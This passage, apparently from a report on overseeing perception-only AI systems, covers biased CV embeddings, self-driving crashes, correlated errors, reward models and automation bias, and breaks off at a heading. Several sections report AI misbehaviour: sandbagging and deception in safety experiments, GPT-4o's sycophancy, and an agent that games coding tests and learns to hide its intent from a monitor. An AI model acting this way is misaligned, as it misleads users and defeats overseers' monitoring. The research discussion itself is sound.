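White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names beat Black men's in every test. CVs from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than CVs from the wrong one, so even a slight effect of the name could change who makes the shortlist.

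Wilson and Caliskan originally chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used White names that were about as common as the Black names, the result reversed: Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models apparently responded to how common a name was as well as to the group it suggested. This may make little difference to applicants, because real names also vary in how common they are, but an auditor would reach opposite conclusions about which group the model favours depending on which of these two reasonable ways they used to choose names.

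Later tests of chat models have had mixed results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked 13 of them to accept or reject CVs. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the original ChatGPT, favoured White and male names, and its gap between men and women was 1.92 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku had a larger gap of 5.8 points in favour of women, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap. The paper suggests that alignment training shifted the models' preferences towards women and minorities. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless copies and found that some models marked people down for having any name that signalled race or gender, while others marked them up. Neither study shows how today's embedding models rank CVs, because a chat model's yes or no is a different output from a similarity score.

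More direct evidence about current embeddings comes from pathology, where models convert images of tissue into embeddings that other software uses to identify cancer. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that, in the ten models it examined, how close two images' embeddings were depended strongly on whether the images came from the same hospital. The type of cancer mattered more than the hospital in only one model. For all but one, software could predict the hospital from the embedding with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

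That alone doesn't prove that the models make mistakes because of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes cues that an embedding contains from cues that a prediction relies on, and says that showing reliance takes an experiment, such as scanning the same tissue on two machines. In the study of ten models, however, the classification errors came from images that resembled others from the same hospital, which suggests that users should worry about reliance too.

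Developers can reduce the fault considerably. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten pathology models to ignore differences in staining and scanning. On an index where 1 means that biology fully determines which images a model places close together, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before retraining, automatic grouping of one model's embeddings matched the hospitals moderately well and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the groups matched the presence of cancer instead, even though none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the retraining. Accuracy on other tasks generally improved slightly. The company Waiv both developed and tested the method. The average is still below 1, so hospital-specific errors remain possible.

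Embeddings can also differ from people's sense of what belongs together. Researchers call the degree of agreement representational alignment. They can measure it by showing people and models three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. A model's answer is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar embeddings. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they attend to features such as background colour and texture.

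In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured this disagreement and then reduced it. They adapted one large vision model to imitate human answers, used it to generate many more such answers, and trained other vision models on them.

| Pictures to compare | Original models agree with people | Retrained models agree with people | People agree with each other |
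|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the worst original model was barely better than chance at broad comparisons. Retrained models could exceed the agreement between people because the researchers scored them against the majority answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, did about as well as the better original vision models or slightly better, so scale alone had not removed the difference.

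The retrained models were usually better at other tasks too. When they had to learn a category from a single picture, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. But agreement with people is sometimes the wrong aim. A tumour detector is useful partly because it can distinguish patches of tissue that look alike to a doctor. People's judgements of who looks similar may also include prejudices that a developer would want to keep out.

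### Could a classifier hide an aim?

Some researchers use "misaligned" in a stronger sense, for a system that has its own aim and behaves well during tests so that it can pursue that aim later. To do this, a system needs an aim that extends beyond its current answer and a way to tell when people are testing it.

A small classifier with fixed weights almost certainly has neither. It always returns the same score for the same picture, and it keeps no record of earlier pictures. A tester can therefore learn how it behaves in use by running it on a random sample of the pictures it handles there, since it cannot treat those pictures differently during a test. The proof by Bengio and colleagues, discussed above, gives a further reason to doubt that ordinary training on fixed data would produce a hidden aim.

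Small classifiers can still get inflated test scores. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* identifies leakage as one of the most direct causes of shortcuts. Leakage occurs when a test includes information the model won't have in use, such as a hint prepared from the correct answer. The model then appears to have gamed the test, even though the tester made the mistake.

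A person can also build in a deception. Someone who controls the training data could teach a face matcher to accept anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses. The aim would belong to that person, but the concealment could work very well. If one picture in 100,000 contained the glasses, a random test of 1,000 pictures would have only about a 1% chance of including one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

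Someone who exempted small classifiers from tests for scheming would therefore still need to know who had trained them and on what.

It is harder to rule out misalignment in large general models, because even one that only labels complaints or scans may be able to reason about its situation. Language models have behaved deceptively in safety experiments, and some have deliberately given wrong answers after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. Those experiments usually gave the model a goal or a reason to deceive. A model that only returns labels has fewer opportunities to deceive, but if it recognised an artificial test case, it could still label that case more carefully than a real one.

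The evidence on large models that read images points to something simpler. *MIRAGE* (2026) took six widely used tests of visual understanding and removed the pictures. It defines a model's "mirage-score" as

$$\text{mirage-score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}}$$

A model that answered 80% of questions correctly with the pictures and 60% without them would score 75%, because 60 is 75% of 80. Across the tests, scores ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical tests were among the most susceptible. Every frontier model got more of its accuracy from the questions alone than from seeing the pictures. Guessing explains part of this, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. The rest probably comes from clues in the wording and from knowing which diagnoses are common.

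These results can be explained without a hidden aim, and the experiment did not look for one. They are still a problem for a hospital that wants a second opinion on a scan. If the model takes its answer from the patient's notes, it can agree with the doctor for the same reasons the doctor already had, so its agreement adds little evidence. The fault is also hard to detect from the answer alone, because an answer that ignores the image can be identical to one that uses it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image, then tests whether the model's internal activity reveals which answers don't depend on the image.

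A hidden aim would matter most in a language model that monitors other AI systems, because the model could deliberately label harmful conduct as safe. An overseer can learn almost nothing about that risk from tumour detectors, and would have to test the monitor itself, preferably with cases it can't distinguish from real ones.

### Ordinary error under a grander name

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still object to the word "misaligned". Statisticians have long known about biased labels, unrepresentative samples and measures that don't capture what they are supposed to. On this view, calling a chest X-ray classifier misaligned only makes these problems sound more dramatic, by associating them with a debate about machines that might turn against people.

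Much of this is right. Obermeyer and colleagues used standard statistics to find the cost problem, and they described it as bias from the choice of label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the same problem "label bias", which is more precise than "misalignment". Many other mistakes by perception systems are ordinary errors that need no new term. If a tumour detector misses a growth because the scan is blurred, a sharper scan or more training examples would probably help.

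The word "misaligned" is useful where better performance on the objective would not help. A perfect cost predictor would still have sent too few Black patients for extra care. The COVID-19 networks were already accurate on new pictures from their own sources, so doctors could not have learned from a higher score there whether the networks could recognise the disease. Both systems had low error rates by their developers' own measures. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* attributes the failure in the cost case to a misalignment between the target and its proxy, not to model bias in the conventional sense. It adds that the algorithm would have passed a conventional check of whether cost was a reliable measure.

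An accuracy test can reveal ordinary error, but it can't show whether the labels are the right ones or whether the test pictures resemble those in use. Someone who knows what the system is for has to question both. The developer of the cost predictor could have run accuracy tests for years without learning that it was passing over sick patients.

"Misaligned" fits embedding models less well, because a developer who trains a general one has usually not decided how it should treat names or starfish, so there may be no stated intention for the model to violate. Whether its groupings are a fault depends on how it is used. Sensitivity to names is useful in a search for a particular person but harmful when an employer ranks CVs. An embedding model may therefore be acceptable when its developer releases it and misaligned once an employer uses it in a hiring system, even though its weights are the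 same.

The word "misaligned" can also mislead if it suggests intent. An overseer might spend a week looking for signs of deceit in a pneumothorax classifier, which can't deceive anyone. It would be more useful to spend that week collecting X-rays of pneumothorax patients who had not yet received a drain and checking how many the classifier misses.

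## How does an output become an action?

A label has no effect until a person or a program uses it. A program usually follows a rule that its developers wrote in advance, and that rule determines how much harm a wrong label can do. Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence, because they record both what their sensors detected and what the car did next. The perception software only finds, labels and locates objects, so on its own it would count as perception-only. Other software predicts where the objects will go and determines when the car should brake.

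### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

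The perception software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Prediction software then estimated the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the prediction software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

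| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
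| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new, stationary object, even though she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, rather than across it. With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

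An ordinary accuracy test would not measure this problem. Suppose a car discards a pedestrian's movement history whenever the pedestrian's label changes, and two classifiers each label the pedestrian correctly in 40 of 50 successive video frames. The first classifier gets the opening ten frames wrong and the rest right, so its label changes once and the prediction software then has 40 frames of movement to use. The second gets every fifth frame wrong, so its label changes 19 times and the software never has more than four frames to use. Both classifiers are 80% accurate, but the second is far more dangerous in this car.

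The rest of the pipeline made the problem worse. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This is the same trade-off as in setting a threshold, but made in the software that controls the brakes. The human operator, who was supposed to take over during that second, had been looking at a phone. When the second ended, the system began to slow the car only gradually, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard if doing so could only soften a crash. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

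Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. A British research centre later recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

After the crash, Uber changed the prediction software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also phased out the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard to soften an impact. None of these changes made the classifier better at recognising a woman with a bicycle, yet the NTSB found that some of Uber's changes could have directly affected the outcome. An inspector who examined only the classifier could have measured how often it mislabelled pedestrians, but could not have determined what the car would do when that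 happened.

### A collision from the wrong side

The system in the Uber crash reacted too late, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a wrong label caused a driverless car to start moving when it should have stayed still. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the car, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Carrier Management (2024) reported an engineering firm's finding that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. The car hit the woman and then failed to locate her, because most of her body was out of the lidar's view. One wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

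The car's software then classified the crash as a side impact and, as Fortune (2024) reported, began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. Cruise said the car moved forward about 20 feet, dragging her. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* gives the speed as 12.4 kilometres per hour.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, since a stopped car can cause another crash. Whether it is sensible in a particular case depends on how likely the label is to be wrong and how bad the result would be. Let p be the chance that someone is under the car, H the harm of dragging that person and h the harm of blocking the lane when nobody is there. Pulling over is the better choice only if

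$$p\,H < (1-p)\,h$$

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the probability of dragging someone is below about 0.1%. A planner that receives only the label "side impact" can't make this comparison. A perception system can therefore cause harm by leaving out its uncertainty, even if it returns the most likely label.

### Recent investigations

US regulators have continued to find problems of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and sees the road only through cameras. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, upgraded an investigation into how FSD handles glare, dust and other conditions that obscure the view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's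 answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The suspected defect is in a second perception system, which checks whether the cameras can still see well enough and is supposed to warn the driver if they can't. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Such a system only returns a label and an alert, but a false negative removes the driver's cue to take over. NHTSA wrote in a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers may not have known they needed to intervene. It asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare.

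The agency has not reached a final finding. Tesla said, based on its own analysis, that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, this stage has historically been the last before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

A car with limited vision does less damage at parking speed. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) covers a Tesla feature that drives a parked car to its owner. These impacts also involved blocked cameras and limits on what the system could see, but the agency described the result as minor property damage.

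In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, after one of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. Waymo recalled the software that December. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another incident, in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A person supplied the wrong label here, but the same answer from a classifier could have had the same effect.

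In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the agency had counted came after the software fix, according to a blog post that quotes the agency's filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

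These cases are weaker evidence about perception than the Uber crash. A car that passes a school bus may have missed the stop arm, or it may have detected the arm and planned badly, and a bystander's video can't show which. NHTSA is also investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. It defines the problem by the law the car broke, which doesn't establish whether the cameras misread the signal. Only detailed records can settle such questions. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Exempting perception software from record-keeping would make its part in a crash even harder to determine.

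### Unplanned users

A car's designers know which software uses the perception output, but in many organisations nobody knows which systems use a model's output. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that a model judged low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes as part of a larger decision pipeline. The paper offers no data, but engineers at Google had already described one way this happens. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model.

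Suppose a hospital's tumour detector writes its scores to a shared database, and doctors review every scan that scores above 0.6. The scheduling department starts using the scores too, giving urgent appointments to patients above 0.8. A year later the developer changes the scale, so that scans that used to score 0.85 now score 0.70, and lowers the doctors' threshold to match. The doctors see the same scans as before, but many patients with suspected tumours no longer get urgent appointments. No one has decided that these patients should wait, and every accuracy test gives the same result as before the change.

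Sculley and colleagues also described correction cascades, in which a team builds a second model to adjust the output of the first. For example, if the first model tends to score children's scans too low, the second might add 0.1 to those scores. If the first model's developers later fix the fault, the second model still adds 0.1, which makes children's scores too high and the whole pipeline worse than before the fix.

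The paper reports engineering experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur, but it describes a difficulty for any exemption based on a system's use. The tumour detector's developer could truthfully have declared one use, helping doctors read scans, while the hospital also relied on it for another. An access list showing which programs read the scores would have revealed the second use with little effort.

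### Two detectors and one mistake

Engineers often combine detectors to reduce errors. Suppose a station has two weapon detectors, each of which wrongly flags 2% of unarmed people, and guards stop someone only if both go off. If the detectors err independently, the chance that both wrongly flag an unarmed person is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Among 100,000 unarmed people, the guards would stop about 40, instead of 2,000 with one detector.

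Now suppose both detectors use the same embedding, and it places folded umbrellas close to guns. If they make all their mistakes on the same people, the second detector never corrects the first. Both go off for 2% of unarmed people, and the guards stop 2,000 of them, exactly as they would with one detector. In general, if f is each detector's false positive rate and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the joint rate is

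$$P(\text{both wrong}) = f^2 + \rho\,f(1-f)$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint failure rate of 0.24%, about six times the rate for independent detectors. Testing each detector alone can't reveal the correlation, so someone has to run both on the same people and count how often they fail together.

Combining fair systems can also produce an unfair one, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition*. In much of the paper, they define fairness as giving similar people similar chances of each outcome, but they found related problems with definitions that compare groups.

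Suppose each detector at the station wrongly flags 2% of unarmed men and 2% of unarmed women, so each passes a test for equal error rates. The detectors' mistakes about men are unrelated, but both react to the wire in some women's clothing and therefore flag the same women. If guards stop only people flagged by both detectors, they stop 0.04% of unarmed men and 2% of unarmed women. Women are then 50 times as likely to be stopped by mistake, a disparity that doesn't appear in either detector's error rates.

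Dwork and Ilvento also showed that careful design can combine unfair parts into a fair system. Testing the parts therefore can't replace testing the whole system, whether the parts pass or fail.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Separate organisations can share mistakes in the same way if they use the same model or build on the same training data. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the mistakes were independent, all five employers would reject about 0.03% of the suitable people who applied to all of them. If they used the same software in the same way, all five would reject 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference.

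Monoculture can also hurt the organisations that adopt it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that compete for candidates and proved that the firms can end up with worse hires overall when they all choose a shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. If the shared algorithm ranks a strong candidate too low, every firm underrates that candidate.

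The effect of sharing components varies in practice. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that sharing training data reliably led to more people receiving bad outcomes from every system. Sharing a general model that developers had adapted to different tasks had mixed effects, depending on the method of adaptation. The two weapon detectors with a common embedding are therefore an extreme case, and real detectors would probably share only some of their mistakes.

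*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that process text, images and speech, and found that some users were misclassified by every available model. Improvements in individual models rarely made this less common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so checking one model's output with another supplier's model may provide less protection than it appears to.

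### Predictions that change the data

An output can also affect the data that developers use to test and retrain the model. If officers open only the bags that a baggage scanner flags, the weapons it misses never enter the data. The next version may learn to flag fewer harmless bags but still miss the same weapons.

When the output changes the outcome itself, the problem is performative prediction, which the bank forecast illustrated earlier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when developers respond by retraining again and again. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining is certain to approach such a model when

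$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error that training minimises rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how sensitive the slope of that error is to changes in the data or the model.

Suppose software forecasts how many drug offences police will record in a district each month, and the police send more patrols where the forecast is higher. With no extra patrols they would record 10 offences. Each additional forecast offence leads to enough patrolling to record another half, so

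$$\text{recorded offences} = 10 + 0.5 \times \text{forecast}$$

If the developer measures squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition is ε < 1. In this example, ε is 0.5. A forecast of 10 leads to 15 recorded offences, a new forecast of 15 leads to 17.5, and the forecasts approach 20. At that point the forecast is right every month, although it is twice as high as it would be without the extra patrols. If each forecast offence led to 1.2 additional recorded ones, the forecasts would go from 10 to 22 to 36 and keep rising until the police had no more officers to send.

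The theorem assumes that the error measure has a convenient shape. This is generally not true for large neural networks, so the theorem can't be used to certify a modern classifier. But it shows that a stable and accurate model can still be a poor guide to what would happen if the model weren't used. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the smallest error once its own effects are taken into account. Neither is necessarily best for the people in the district, because both definitions concern only forecast error.

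### Accurate and harmful

In a medical version of this problem, patients die while the model's test results improve. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that a prediction model can harm patients when doctors act on its predictions, yet still be good at distinguishing patients who do well from those who do badly.

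The simplest case has two groups of patients, and doctors have previously treated everyone. Let a be the survival rate of the group with the better outlook and b that of the group with the worse outlook. A hospital then uses the model to withhold treatment from the second group, whose survival rate becomes b′. If

$$b' < b < a$$

the policy has harmed the second group, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. The only requirement is that the treatment was helping the patients who lost it.

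Suppose software uses scans to measure how fast tumours grow. All patients receive radiotherapy, and 80 of 100 with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, compared with 50 of 100 with fast-growing tumours. The hospital then decides that radiotherapy is wasted on patients with a poor outlook and stops giving it to those with fast-growing tumours. Of the next 100 patients in each group, 80 with slow-growing tumours survive for six months but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do, so 30 more people die than before.

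A model's performance is often measured by the chance that it predicts a better outlook for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. That chance rose from 66% before the change to 80% after it. A manager who monitored only this number would conclude that the software had improved.

A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs, would reveal the problem. The model had given patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it changed nothing. A hospital should therefore investigate a loss of calibration before correcting it. If it just retrains the model on the new patients, the model will correctly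 predict 20% survival, and the test results will no longer show evidence of harm.

The result shows that predictions can harm patients, not that they usually do. If the treatment had been useless or harmful to the second group, withholding it would have done no damage or even helped. Measuring accuracy can't distinguish these cases. Doing so requires evidence of how treatment affects each group, preferably from a randomised trial of the whole policy.

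### Scores that train other systems

A reward model is a perception-only system whose output shapes the behaviour of another AI. It reads an answer written by a language model and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. If r is the score, a common formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

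If a reward model scores one answer two points higher than another, the difference corresponds to an 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher scores. The reward model never writes to a user or runs a command. Developers can remove it before they release the product, but the effects of its mistakes remain in the language model.

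A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and strong optimisation widens the gap between the two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

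In one method, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. For this method the researchers found that the true quality, as judged by the large model, followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers improves quality by about 0.75, and picking the best of 150 improves it by about 1, which is the maximum. Picking the best of 22,000 brings the gain back down to 0.75, although the reward model gives the chosen answer a higher score than ever. Larger reward models and more training data generally postponed the decline. The experiment couldn't show how closely the large model itself matched human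 judgement.

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard pre-release tests had generally looked good.

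A more accurate reward model does not always train a language model better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can make training extremely slow. This happens when it gives the language model's typical answers nearly equal scores, which provides too weak a signal to learn from. The same reward model can work well with one language model and badly with another, so testing the reward model alone can't establish how it will perform.

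The risk is more serious when the scorer is supposed to detect misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to monitor the written reasoning of an AI agent that was learning to program. The agent sometimes cheated by making tests pass without solving the task, and its reasoning often stated the plan openly. The monitor was good at catching this when the researchers only observed its output. When they also used that output as a penalty in training and optimised strongly against it, the agent learned to hide its intention and continued to cheat.

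An overseer could approve this monitor as a classifier after correctly measuring its accuracy. To know whether it would still catch cheating a month later, the overseer would also have to find out whether anyone was using its labels to train the agent.

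## Does a person in between make exemption safe?

A driverless car brakes or pulls over by rule, but many perception systems pass their output to a doctor, an officer or a clerk who can reject it. If these people caught nearly every mistake, even a poor system would do little harm, so exempting it would carry little risk. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong output and counting how often they reject it.

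The main reason for doubt is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a doctor to order a biopsy because software marked healthy tissue, or to overlook a tumour because the software marked nothing.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising what they show. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had prepared but the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

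| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. They still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

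These figures probably overstate the problem in clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes than the experiment's 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on the radiologists' answers. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

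A 2026 University of Nottingham experiment did include that comparison, using a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers went through 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with the software. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the typical reader caught 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less when the software had marked nothing.

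Suppose software misses 20 of 100 cancers. A reader who examined those 20 cases independently would miss about 6 (29%), while a reader influenced by the software would miss about 12 (61%). The influenced reader still catches some of the software's mistakes, but about twice as many cancers go undetected.

The Nottingham readers coped better with false alarms. They cleared 39% of the 14 cases that the software wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The software put three marks on one healthy woman's images, with suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. The researchers concluded that suppliers should set thresholds to avoid misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But a lower threshold produces more marks, and cases with at least four marks took 34 seconds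 to read instead of 25.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms misled junior doctors reading brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable when they worked without the software, but only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the contrast suggests that a rule requiring "a person" to review the output omits an important factor, the reviewer's experience.

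### When review makes the result worse

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes but can also reject output that was right. Let a be the share of cases the software gets right, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and u the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)\,c$$

and the reviewer improves on the software only if

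$$(1-a)\,c > a\,u$$

In the mammogram experiment with prepared suggestions, 28 of the 40 test suggestions were right, so a was 70%. If the accuracy rates in the table apply to those 40 cases, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group would then have done better than someone who copied every suggestion, by about one percentage point.

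The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. When the software's accuracy, a, is 95%, the reviewer has to correct mistakes at more than 19 times the rate of spoiling right answers. A reviewer who spoils 2% of the right answers must correct more than 38% of the mistakes to raise overall accuracy. Legislators therefore can't assume that adding a reviewer makes the system more accurate, although a reviewer who adds a few harmless errors while preventing wrongful arrests is still useful.

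Experiments on many other tasks have had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That would be 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

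MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the losses were in making decisions, while tasks such as writing showed more promise. Combinations of people and AI also did better where people outperformed the AI, but where people were worse, giving them the final say tended to reduce accuracy. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

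This comparison is the right one for judging an exemption, because the person is supposed to make up for the software's faults. It is demanding, though, since a hospital whose doctors improve with AI has gained something even if the software alone would have done slightly better. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so it probably outperforms people in more tasks now.

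### The MASAI trial

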